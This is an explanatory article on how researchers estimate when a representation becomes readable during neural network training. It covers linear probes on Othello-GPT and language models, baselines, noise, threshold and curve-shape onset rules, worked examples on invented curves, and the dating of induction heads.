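# Defining and Estimating When a Representation Appears During Training

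## How researchers date a representation from saved checkpoints

Dating a representation means estimating when, during a neural network's training, some property of the network's input becomes readable from its internal activity. A network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and training changes them gradually over thousands or millions of steps. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, run the same test on each copy, and report the step at which the test starts to succeed. They call that step the onset of the representation.

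### Reading a board from a list of moves

Much of this work uses a small network called Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on 20 million transcripts of Othello games made of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. Each transcript lists only the squares played, such as A4 or H6. The network receives no board or rules, and its only task is to predict the next move. Training reduces the share of its top predictions that are illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%.

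A network that does this well might keep some internal record of the board. Researchers can check by examining its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each layer produces 512 activations after every move. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and predicts the state of a square. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible state and picks the state with the highest sum. Reading the whole board takes 64 linear probes, one per square. A program replays the games to supply the correct boards for training the probes, while the network's weights stay fixed.

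Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the error rate never fell below 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 held-out games, which showed that the model represented the board linearly, but by player instead of colour.

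In this literature, a network represents a property if a simple probe can recover the property from its activations. This is a weak sense of "represents", since a network might carry information that it never uses. Both teams therefore also edited the activations, for instance so that a disc appeared to have changed sides, and found that the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. However, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) caution in *From States to Dynamics* that a model can score almost perfectly on both legal moves and board probes while relying on memorized patterns in its training sequences. An onset date ordinarily rests on the probe alone, so it marks when the property became recoverable, whether or not the network uses it.

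### From checkpoints to a date

The Othello results above describe a finished network. Dating repeats the measurement across training, in six steps:

1. Save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights at one point in training.
2. Run one set of inputs through every checkpoint and record the activations.
3. Train a fresh probe at each checkpoint, that is, a new one fitted only to that checkpoint's activations.
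4. Score each probe on held-out data, meaning examples that it did not encounter while it was fitted.
5. Plot the scores against training step. The result is the checkpoint curve.
6. Apply an onset rule, a procedure that turns the curve into one date.

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) dated a representation in the language model OLMo-2 1B using 37 of its public checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. At each checkpoint, the study trained a new linear probe on each of the model's 16 layers to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral counterparts such as "She greeted the woman". The onset was the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the layers, reached 0.70. Average accuracy was 0.586 at step 0 and 0.76 at step 1,000, so the onset was step 1,000.

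Each checkpoint needs a fresh probe because training can move information around inside a network. A probe fitted at the end of training reads the board from certain directions in the activations, and an early checkpoint may hold the same information along different ones. Reusing the late probe would then measure how far the early network resembles the late one, rather than whether it encodes the board. However, fitting a separate probe at each checkpoint adds random variation to every point on the curve.

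The inputs also need to stay the same across checkpoints. AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself, so its games change as it improves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed every checkpoint on positions from a fixed archive of human games, so any change in score had to come from the network. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) shows what can happen when the inputs change. The model in that experiment wrote short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Every 4,000 training steps, Jin and Rinard trained new probes to predict the robot's position and surroundings from the model's activations as it wrote. About a fifth of the way through training, the model was producing the same nine-command program for every task. The positions and surroundings to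 be predicted therefore barely varied, and the early probe scores were extremely noisy.

### Why the curve does not start at chance

A square on the Othello board has three possible states, so blind guessing is right a third of the time. A predictor can score much higher than that without any learned representation of the board, so a checkpoint curve that rises above 33% doesn't necessarily show learning. Researchers call the score available without such a representation a baseline, and Othello has several.

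Some baselines come from simple counting. The game opens with four discs and gains one with each move, so on average a little under half of the squares are empty, and always answering "empty" is right about 47% of the time. (Li and colleagues give this guess an error rate of 52.95% in their main text, which fits the count, but they swap the error rate and the accuracy in a footnote.) Nanda and colleagues instead guessed each square's most common state at each move in 60,000 games, which scored 61.8%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, added a record of which player had placed a disc where, ignoring every flip, and reached about 80%.

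| Method | Accuracy per square | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess among three states | 33% | arithmetic |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 34–37% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Always "empty" | about 47% | disc count |
| Most common state for that square and move | 61.8% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 71–73% | Li and colleagues |
| Disc placements without flips | about 80% | Garg |
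| Linear probe, trained network, mine/yours/empty | up to 99.6% | Nanda and colleagues |

The final score is higher than every baseline in the table. For the black/white/empty labels, however, Garg's linear probe reached only about 75% on the trained network. That is far above chance but below the accuracy that disc placements alone provide, so it gives no reason to think that the network tracks flips.

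Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, and a probe can often undo part of the scrambling. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives the general result that, with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any sufficiently smooth property of the input. In the paper's simulation, whose inputs depended on two hidden coordinates, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough for nearly perfect recovery. The 71–73% that Li and colleagues found for untrained networks is therefore unsurprising. The 34–37% that Nanda and colleagues found is harder to understand, because a probe that always answered "empty" would beat it. This low figure probably reflects how the probe was fitted more than how little information an untrained network carries.

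If the untrained network already scores 72%, a rule that places the onset at 70% accuracy puts it at step 0, before any training. Careful studies therefore measure a baseline for each property instead of assuming one. In work on language models, *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares each probe with three controls: a probe at step 0, a probe that receives only the words of the prompt, and a probe on random numbers. The prompt-only control identifies properties that can be predicted from the wording alone, and the random-number control shows whether the classifier can fit anything at all. McGrath and colleagues similarly tried to predict each chess concept from the raw board position alone.

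### Three sources of noise

Suppose that the baseline is sound. The curve will still wobble, and the wobble has separate causes that call for separate remedies.

One source of uncertainty is the finite number of test items. The same probe would score slightly differently on another thousand games. Positions from a single game also resemble one another, so a thousand games of 60 moves provide much less independent evidence than 60,000 unrelated positions. Garg therefore resamples whole games when computing the margin of error.

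The estimated onset also depends on the probe seed, which controls the random choices made in fitting a probe and in splitting the data into training and test portions. Reblitz-Richardson repeated one analysis of the same model with four different splits, and the estimated onset ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000.

Another source of uncertainty is the training seed, which determines a network's random initial weights and the order of its training data. A different seed produces a different network, which might acquire the same representation earlier or later. Researchers can measure this effect only by retraining, which takes a lot of computing power. McGrath and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second full run of AlphaZero and found that the chess concepts developed in a very similar way. Many studies have only one run. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers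 on several variants of Othello, but used one fixed seed and trained each model once because they had limited computing power. A larger test set or more probe fits would reduce the other uncertainties in such a study, but not the uncertainty due to the seed.

### An invented curve for worked numbers

Real curves mix all these effects, which makes them awkward for arithmetic. The following curve is invented, and no experiment produced it:

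A(t) = 0.5 + 0.45 · t² / (t² + 4000²)

Here t is the training step and A(t) is the accuracy of a fresh probe on a property with two equally common values, such as whether a given square is occupied in a suitably balanced set of positions. The curve starts at 0.5, which is chance accuracy and, for simplicity, also the baseline. It rises slowly, then faster, and is steepest near step 2,300. At step 4,000 it reaches 0.725, halfway between its start and its ceiling of 0.95. It then flattens, passing 0.86 at step 8,000 and 0.905 at step 12,000, and approaches the ceiling without reaching it.

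The example curve has no jump or corner that marks the step at which the representation appears, so anyone who wants a single date has to choose a rule for picking it. More measurements would not help, because the curve already has no noise or gaps.

### What depends on the date

Onset dates would be a technical detail if nobody drew conclusions from them, but three kinds of claim lean on them heavily.

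Some studies use checkpoints to compare when a model learns different things. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained the language model RoBERTa, saved about 62 checkpoints and tested each for several kinds of knowledge. In one set of grammatical tests, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of training, while most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach 97% of their best score. Reblitz-Richardson likewise found that probes could detect morally loaded words by step 1,000, but could not detect moral meaning that depends on a combination of words until about step 5,000. Such an order may partly reflect the tests. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the four properties in that study appeared in order of how easily a simple word-counting classifier could separate the sentences.

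Another claim is that a representation appears before the behavior it supports. If that were generally true, researchers might use probes to predict which abilities a model is about to gain. The evidence is divided. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on arithmetic and similar tasks, and found that probes could extract correct answers before the models produced them reliably. For two-digit addition in the smallest model, the probe scored 75% and the model 43% at the last checkpoint before the model passed Billa's test for having learned the task. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the probe had to name only one token (here, a single character) and the model had to get the whole answer right. He et al. scored the probe and the model on the same two-way choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are".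 In Pythia-6.9B, another language model with public checkpoints, the probe was close to its ceiling by step 512, while the model's own preference was still at chance. Jin and Rinard, by contrast, found that the representation of the robot's state and the ability to write correct programs improved together.

Finally, researchers use dates to argue that a change in training makes something happen sooner. He et al. varied the learning rate, which scales the weight updates, for only the readout, the final matrix that turns a small language model's last activations into scores for each possible next token. When the rate was normal or four times normal, the model's outputs had caught up by step 1,024 with what a probe could decode. When the rate was cut to a quarter, this took until step 2,048. They trained only one model per setting, so the comparison doesn't measure variation between training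 seeds.

Each of these claims compares dates, and the comparison is clear only if "onset" is clearly defined. Some researchers define onset as the training step at which the score reaches a threshold they have chosen. Others define it as a change in the shape of the curve, such as the step at which a flat stretch starts to rise. Skeptics of both definitions argue that a single date summarizes a gradual process poorly, and that researchers should describe the whole curve instead.

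## The view that an onset is a threshold crossing

A threshold rule, such as Reblitz-Richardson's 0.70, is simple. Anyone who applies the same threshold to the same curve will compute the same date, without having to assume that the curve is S-shaped or has a corner.

### Why researchers use thresholds

Engineers who compare training algorithms face a similar problem. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) argues for using a threshold, which means fixing a target error rate and measuring how long each run takes to first reach it. The paper compares two training runs of one image classifier, which ended with error rates of 24.0% and 24.4%. Their error curves crossed several times, so neither run was faster throughout, and the curves of each run's best result so far crossed too. The area under each curve would give a single number, but that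 number would be improved by early gains that make no difference to the finished model. Dahl and colleagues accept that any target is somewhat arbitrary, and argue that this makes it more important to agree on one before comparing anything. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) still uses fixed targets, on nine training tasks.

The parallel with probes is imperfect. The benchmark's target is set independently of the curves, close to the best error rate that standard methods reliably achieve. Researchers have no comparable basis for deciding whether a probe should reach 70% or 80% before the representation counts as present.

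A fixed threshold has the advantage of giving the same onset date on any scale. For example, replotting accuracy as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) stretches the top and bottom of the curve. This can move the curve's steepest point, but the threshold crossing stays at the same step if researchers convert the threshold too.

Thresholds also take little compute to apply, because the rule needs only a yes or no from each checkpoint. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses binary search to find when Pythia models first answer a task correctly. The search tests a checkpoint in the middle of training, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. Binary search would save even more compute for representations, because each test requires fitting a new probe.

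Defenders of thresholds can concede that each date is arbitrary and rely instead on the order of the dates. If one network learns everything half as fast as another, all its dates double, but their order stays the same. Some evidence supports this pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that the same ability could appear at different points in training when the seed changed. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked the ability to continue a repeated sequence, along with a simpler component that looks back one token (a word or part of a word). The component came first in all seven sets of public checkpoints, from three families of models. In OLMo-1, the component was present at 8 billion training tokens and the ability followed at 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the figures were 1 billion and 21 billion.

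### Four threshold rules

Researchers can apply the idea in several ways. In the formulas below, A(t) is the score at step t, and "min" means the earliest step that meets the condition. The dates come from treating the example curve as continuous, so they are not rounded to the nearest checkpoint.

| Rule | Onset | Setting | Date on the example curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | min{t : A(t) ≥ θ} | θ = 0.7 | 3,578 |
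| Fraction of the best score | min{t : A(t) ≥ α · A_best} | α = 0.9, A_best = 0.95 | 7,732 |
| Margin above the baseline | min{t : A(t) ≥ b + δ} | b = 0.5, δ = 0.2 | 3,578 |
| Sustained crossing | min{t_k : A(t_k), …, A(t_(k+m−1)) all ≥ θ} | θ = 0.7, m = 3 | 3,578 |

The fraction rule suits comparisons between properties whose scores level off at different heights. For RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues counted the training updates needed for each probe to reach 90%, 95% and 97% of its best performance. The example curve crosses those thresholds at steps 7,732, 11,644 and 15,383.

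However, nobody can apply the fraction rule until training ends, and extending a run can change the date the rule gives for an earlier onset. If training on the example curve stops at step 12,000, the best score is 0.905 instead of 0.95, and the 90% date is step 6,094 instead of step 7,732.

A threshold set at a fraction of the raw score can also fall below chance. Half of 0.95 is 0.475, which is below the chance score of 0.5, so this rule puts the onset at step 0. A threshold set at the baseline plus a fraction of the rise above it avoids this problem. With half of the rise, the onset is at step 4,000.

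The margin rule is for properties that start from different baselines. For a single curve, it is equivalent to a fixed threshold, but across many properties the two can give quite different results. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tested linear probes on an untrained language model, where chance accuracy was 0.50. Median accuracy was already 0.653 for probes on the activations passed between layers and 0.802 for probes on units inside a layer. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would date more than half of the concepts probed inside a layer to step 0. A margin of 0.2 would also fail, because at least half of those concepts would then need an accuracy above 1. Researchers could instead require the probe to close some share of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score.

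No threshold rule can order properties that all jump between the same two neighboring checkpoints. In the same study, median accuracy was 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, and no concept scored below 0.902 at any trained checkpoint. With any threshold up to 0.9, each concept's onset is therefore either at the untrained model or at the first trained checkpoint.

A sustained crossing requires the score to stay above the threshold for m checkpoints in a row. He and colleagues use a rule of this kind, which filters out brief crossings, including those caused by noise. On a curve that never falls, it gives the same onset as a fixed threshold. Researchers still have to say whether the onset is the first or the last of the m checkpoints. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a threshold of 0.8 and m = 3, the onset on the example curve is step 6,000 if they use the first and step 8,000 if they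 use the last. They cannot confirm a crossing at the last checkpoint of a training run.

### How far the threshold moves the date

For the example curve, the effect of the threshold is easy to compute. Setting A(t) equal to θ and solving for t gives

t = 4000 · √(f / (1 − f)), where f = (θ − 0.5) / 0.45.

Here f is the share of the total rise that the curve has completed when it reaches the threshold. A threshold of 0.6 gives an onset at step 2,138, and a threshold of 0.9 gives one at step 11,314, more than five times as late. The onset is most sensitive to the threshold where the curve is flat. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.61 delays the onset by about 140 steps, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 delays it by about 1,490. At a threshold of 0.95 or above, there is no onset.

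If every curve shifted by the same proportion, the order would survive. But curves with different ceilings can trade places. Consider a second invented curve, for a property that the network picks up sooner but never represents as well:

B(t) = 0.5 + 0.35 · t² / (t² + 2500²)

This curve levels off at 0.85.

| Threshold | Onset on A (ceiling 0.95) | Onset on B (ceiling 0.85) | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
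| 0.6 | 2,138 | 1,581 | B |
| 0.7 | 3,578 | 2,887 | B |
| 0.8 | 5,657 | 6,124 | A |
| 0.9 | 11,314 | never | A |

The two curves cross at step 5,280, where both have an accuracy of 0.786. B appears first if the threshold is below 0.786, and A appears first if it is above.

Defining onset as the point where a curve completes a set fraction of its own rise removes the reversal. B then comes first whatever the fraction, and A always takes 1.6 times as long. But this rule compares how quickly the curves approach their own ceilings. A researcher who wants to know when a property becomes readable enough for some purpose needs a threshold set at a fixed accuracy.

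Changing the fixed threshold does not change the order of the onsets if one curve is above the other throughout training. If the curves cross, a study can report the range of thresholds over which its order holds. For A and B, this would be "B first, up to 0.786".

This check is harder to run when the scores measure different things. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, studied how language models learn to combine made-up word endings that a prompt defines. They fitted smooth curves to OLMo-2-7B's scores and dated several skills, each with its own threshold. The model reached 70% accuracy, the threshold for supplying a single ending, by 338 billion tokens for both kinds of ending. It took about 3.6 trillion tokens to reach 15%, the threshold for writing a new word with the right pair of endings. The thresholds were arbitrary, but the lower one should have favored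 an early date. Because this skill still came last, the reported order is more convincing.

### Do different models learn in the same order?

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether the order is stable. (This is a different team from the one that retrained RoBERTa.) They used the same rules, but to date when models could do something rather than when probes could read something from them.

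The study compared nine models from four families: three sizes of OLMo-2, one OLMo-3 model, the two LLM360 models Amber and Crystal, and three sizes of Pythia. The smallest has 410 million weights and the largest 13 billion. The study tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, all from the first trillion tokens of training.

The paper describes 91 tasks. 53 are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple operations. In one, the correct response to "run" is "RUNNING", which requires both the verb form and the capital letters. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

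Liu and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the onset orders of each pair of models. The correlation is 1 if both models learn the tasks in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Onset rule | Mean over 36 pairs | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.8, sustained for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
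| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.81 comes from a threshold of 0.8 and ten models, with Pythia-2.8B added. The models agree strongly under either fixed threshold but much less under the fraction rules, although the underlying curves are the same. For Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-13B, the correlation is 0.72 with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 0.09 when the threshold is half of the best score.

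Liu and colleagues suggest that the fraction rules go wrong because they depend on how good each model eventually becomes. A weak model that never gets more than 10% of a task right would still pass the "half of best" mark at 5%, perhaps very early. A fixed threshold excludes such cases. They also propose that a fixed threshold marks when the model has formed a working mechanism for the task, though they did not look for the mechanisms directly.

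The explanation is plausible but incomplete. It includes the claim that a stronger model may never reach a relative threshold, which cannot be right, since every model has reached any fraction of its own best score by the time it reaches that score. And if differences in strength fully explained the disagreement, models of similar strength should agree under the fraction rules. The three Pythia models do, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 at half of the best score. But the correlation is only 0.56 for OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B, which belong to one family and differ less in size than the Pythia models do.

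### Shared failures and small tasks

Some of the agreement under fixed thresholds comes from tasks that the models never learn. Liu and colleagues assign all such tasks the same date, just after the end of training. If two models fail the same tasks, those tasks therefore tie for last in both models' rankings.

Shared failures can greatly increase the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learn tasks. If two models fail the same 40 of 100 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders, the expected rank correlation over all 100 tasks is still about 0.77. With 20 shared failures, it is about 0.48.

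Failures of this kind occur in the study. Twelve of the composite tasks ask for a word spelled backwards, and according to the paper, tasks built on reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training. Two models failing the same tasks is real agreement about which tasks are hard, but it is not evidence that they learn the other tasks in the same order. Calculating the correlation only over tasks that both models learned would separate the two kinds of agreement. Tasks with a low but nonzero best score don't raise the correlation in this way under the fraction rules, because those rules give each such task its own date. Part of the gap between 0.86 and 0.53 may therefore come from how the rules handle failure.

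The size of the tasks matters too. Some have more than 100 test items, but one has only five, two have ten and several have between 12 and 20. On a five-item task, the only possible scores are multiples of 20%. The paper defines onset as the checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.8, a model must get all five items right. The fraction rules are especially fragile on small tasks. If a model's best score on a 20-item task is 10%, the "half of best" date is the first checkpoint at which it gets a single item right.

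These problems do not overturn the finding. Random errors on small tasks would normally weaken a correlation between models, so the true agreement on those tasks could be higher than measured. Shared failures strengthen the correlation, and the averages alone do not show which effect is larger.

### Composite tasks dated before their parts

Liu and colleagues also predicted that a model would learn a composite task no earlier than the simple tasks it combines. This held in 54 of the 76 cases they counted. In 19 cases, the model learned the composite task before one of its parts, and in three cases before both. A tie counts in favor of the prediction, and ties are common when around 100 tasks share about 20 possible dates.

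The way the tasks are built offers a simpler explanation, though a model might really learn a combination before its parts. All three cases in which the composite task came before both parts involve finding a first letter. The simple version of this task uses a whole phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", for which the answer is "t". The composite versions use a single word, which may well be easier. Some also have a shortcut, such as the one that asks for the first letter of a word's Spanish translation. In the paper's example, "hello", a model could ignore the translation and still be right, because "hello" and "hola" both start with "h".

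A model can cross a threshold on a composite task without combining the operations the task is named for. Similarly, a probe can reach 70% accuracy on a property by reading something else that is correlated with it.

Another result from the study does not depend on thresholds. For each task, Liu and colleagues extracted a vector that summarizes the model's activations when it answers correctly. They then predicted the whole learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors, without testing the composite task itself during training. Across the nine models, the predicted curves accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in the real ones. This supports the idea that the order of learning reflects something inside the models and is not just a product of the onset rule.

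The predictions are less useful for recovering dates. The percentages measure whether two curves rise and fall together, so they are unaffected by a constant difference in height. The average error in height was between 0.07 and 0.20, depending on the model. On the example curve, an error of 0.1 around a threshold of 0.8 could put the crossing anywhere from step 3,578 to step 11,314.

### Curves that fall after crossing

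The curves discussed so far stay above the threshold after crossing it. Real curves sometimes fall back below it, and a rule that records only the first crossing omits the later fall.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a six-layer transformer that learned to predict the moves of agents walking around a grid. Each agent was pursuing a series of subgoals, such as visiting two colored squares in a certain order, but the training data did not label them. Linear probes could still identify the current subgoal from the network's activations, with accuracy that jumped from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network.

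Kobayashi and colleagues fitted these probes at five points in training, from 16,000 to 256,000 steps, and averaged the results over ten networks with different seeds. Near the output layer, the probes performed worse on networks trained for more than 100,000 steps. Because of the averaging, a dip in a single run is unlikely to explain this decline.

The network still encoded the subgoals. In a separate experiment, the researchers steered it towards a chosen subgoal by editing activations in the middle layers, and this generally worked better the longer the network had trained. The layers nearest the output have to supply only the next move, so they may stop encoding the subgoal in a form that a linear probe can read. The falling curve would then reflect a change in where or how the network encodes the subgoal.

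For a layer like this, the choice of rule can decide whether there is an onset at all. A first-crossing rule might place the onset between 16,000 and 64,000 steps. A rule that requires three consecutive checkpoints above the threshold might give no onset, because with only five checkpoints, a rise followed by a fall may leave fewer than three in a row above it.

When a curve falls after its peak, the fraction rule also gives different onsets depending on whether it uses the best score or the final score. Suppose the example curve rises as usual to 0.80 and then falls to 0.70 by the end of training. Ninety percent of the best score is 0.72, which the curve reaches at step 3,912. Ninety percent of the final score is 0.63, which it reaches at step 2,550, so the decline moves the onset more than 1,300 steps earlier if the rule uses the final score.

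Sometimes the score falls because the model has lost the representation. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that Pythia-70M, a very small language model, acquired the attention pattern that supports continuing a repeated sequence and later lost much of it, with the pattern's score dropping from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. The onset still correctly marks when the pattern first formed, but it doesn't show that the finished model has the pattern.

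Repeated crossings can also change the order of events. Yang and colleagues tested whether a model starts to rely on the question in a prompt, instead of copying from the nearest example, before its answers improve. They blocked the model's access to each part of the prompt in turn and measured which had more effect on the answer. In OLMo-2-13B, the question first had the greater effect at 336 billion tokens, the example did again at 630 billion, and the question did again by 839 billion. Accuracy did not rise above chance until more than 2 trillion tokens, so here the reliance on the question comes first whichever crossing is used as its date.

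In an older model, OLMo-7B-0424, choosing the first crossing or the lasting one changes the order of events. The question first had the greater effect at 838 billion tokens, but the balance stayed close to even until 2.3 trillion. Accuracy passed chance at 1.6 trillion tokens on a fitted curve, or at 2.0 trillion if the date is the first checkpoint above chance. The model therefore came to rely on the question before its accuracy passed chance if the onset is the first crossing, but afterwards if it is the lasting one.

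Binary search is unreliable on curves like these. It discards half of the remaining checkpoints after each test, which is valid only if a model that has succeeded once keeps succeeding. If the score crosses the threshold several times, the search will still find an upward crossing, but not necessarily the first or the last. Testing every checkpoint takes more compute, but it is the only way to find out how many crossings there are.

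## The view that an onset is a change in the shape of the curve

When onset is defined as the step at which a score crosses a threshold, it depends partly on how fast the score climbs. Suppose two networks both stay at 50% accuracy until step 2,000 and then improve, one by 10 percentage points every 1,000 steps and the other by 5. The faster network reaches 70% at step 4,000 and the slower one at step 6,000. A 70% threshold therefore puts their onsets 2,000 steps apart, although both networks began to improve at the same step.

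On this view, if training contains a real transition, researchers should date it by where the curve bends, not by when it reaches a level they picked. In this example, both curves bend at step 2,000. The bend stays at the same step if a different test adds the same amount to every score or multiplies every score by the same factor. Researchers can therefore compare properties with different baselines and ceilings without first deciding how much accuracy is enough.

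### Three ways to locate the change

A piecewise-linear fit approximates the curve with straight lines joined end to end. Statisticians call the joints knots. With one knot at step κ, the fitted score is

a + b·t up to step κ, and a + b·t + d·(t − κ) after it,

where a is the starting height, b is the initial slope and d is the change in slope at the knot. For any given κ, least squares finds the values of a, b and d that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the lines and the measured scores. A computer can therefore try many candidate knots, fit the lines for each one, and keep the knot with the smallest sum. To place two knots, it tries pairs. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *chngpt*, a software package for such models, note that this search always finds the best candidate but is slow on large datasets. A few dozen checkpoints pose no problem.

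A level-shift model replaces the joined lines with two horizontal lines and a jump between them. The fitting procedure tries a split between each pair of neighboring checkpoints, averages the scores on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest sum of squared differences between the scores and their side's average. On the example curve, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 12,000, the best split is between steps 3,000 and 4,000. If training continues to step 20,000, the added high scores raise the second average, and the best split moves to between steps 4,000 and 5,000.

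A sigmoid fit uses a smooth S-shaped curve:

S(t) = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the floor, U is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and m is the midpoint. The researcher fits all four to the scores and reports m as the onset.

| Estimator | Assumed shape | Feature it dates |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear fit | Straight lines joined at knots | A corner, where the slope changes |
| Level-shift model | Two flat stretches and a jump | The boundary between low and high scores |
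| Sigmoid fit | A smooth S | The point halfway between floor and ceiling |

If the score jumps from its lowest level to its highest between two checkpoints, all three features fall in or next to that interval, but if it rises gradually, they can be thousands of steps apart.

### The example curve on two axes

The example curve reaches the halfway point of its rise at step 4,000, but it is steepest much earlier. Its slope at step t is

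A′(t) = 0.9 · 4000² · t / (t² + 4000²)²

The slope is greatest where its derivative is zero, which happens when 4000² − 3t² = 0. This gives t = 4000/√3, or about step 2,309. Accuracy there is only 0.6125, a quarter of the way up.

That calculation assumes a linear axis for training steps. Researchers often use a logarithmic axis instead, on which every doubling of the step count takes up the same width. The slope on that axis is t · A′(t), which equals 0.9 · f · (1 − f), where f is again the completed share of the rise. This is largest when f is one half, so the steepest point is now step 4,000. The point of greatest acceleration moves too.

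| Feature of the example curve | Linear step axis | Logarithmic step axis |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest acceleration | 0 | 2,071 |
| Steepest point | 2,309 | 4,000 |
| Halfway point | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The choice of axis also affects a sigmoid fit. On a logarithmic axis, the example curve is exactly a sigmoid with its midpoint at step 4,000. On a linear axis, no sigmoid matches it exactly, because a sigmoid is steepest halfway up and the example curve is not.

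A threshold crossing doesn't have this problem, since the curve reaches a given accuracy at the same step on either axis. A researcher who dates onsets by shape has to choose an axis instead of a threshold, and can easily do so without noticing.

### Dating induction heads

The approach suits induction heads, which tend to form abruptly. An attention head is a part of a transformer that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head uses this to copy earlier patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B.

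Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models on a billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints per run, spaced most closely early in training. They gave each checkpoint a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head, at each token in the second copy, attended to the token that had followed its match in the first. This score comes from the attention weights, so it needs no probe. For each run, they fitted three joined lines to the curve of the best head's score, for a flat start, a rapid rise and a plateau, and defined the onset as the first knot, where the flat line meets the rising one.

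Three segments give a slope as well as a date, so Aoyama and colleagues could separate "shifting", a change in the onset, from "slanting", a change in how steeply the score rises after it. A threshold would mix the two. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences per weight update), the context size (the number of tokens per sequence) and the share of sequences in which a pair of tokens repeats.

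| Change in training | Onset, in updates | Slope after onset |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Earlier | No clear change |
| Longer contexts | Earlier | Steeper |
| More repeated pairs | No clear change | Steeper |

The last row is the best argument for this method. A model trained on text with few repeated pairs would cross any fixed threshold late, so a researcher might conclude that its induction heads started forming late. The piecewise-linear fit suggests that they started at about the same time as in other models but developed more slowly. The evidence that the onset does not change is thin, though. The rank correlation between repetition and onset was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but the comparison included only a few runs, and the correlation of −0.64 is not small.

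For batch size B and context size C, the onset in updates followed a simple law:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size cuts the predicted number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by about 35%. The law came from 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no detectable difference.

When Aoyama and colleagues converted the predictions to training tokens, the correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.986. This overstates how well the law predicts onsets, because the conversion multiplies both the prediction and the observation by the number of tokens per update. That number ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so the two would correlate to some extent even if the law were poor. Aoyama and colleagues also cross-validated the law, which is a harder test, by fitting it to four fifths of the models and predicting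 the onset, in updates, for the rest. Over five such splits, the predictions explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still a strong result.

Most of these runs used a single seed, so the team trained six of the combinations of batch size and context length with two more seeds each to measure the noise. The standard deviation of the onset across seeds was between about 2% and 16%, depending on the combination. With a batch size of 16, lengthening the context from 64 to 2,048 tokens moved the average onset from about 20,000 updates to 2,900, far more than variation between seeds could explain. But the law was less accurate in the same runs when the batch size rose from 128 to 512, where the onset fell by only 16%, from about 970 updates to 810, instead of the predicted 40%.

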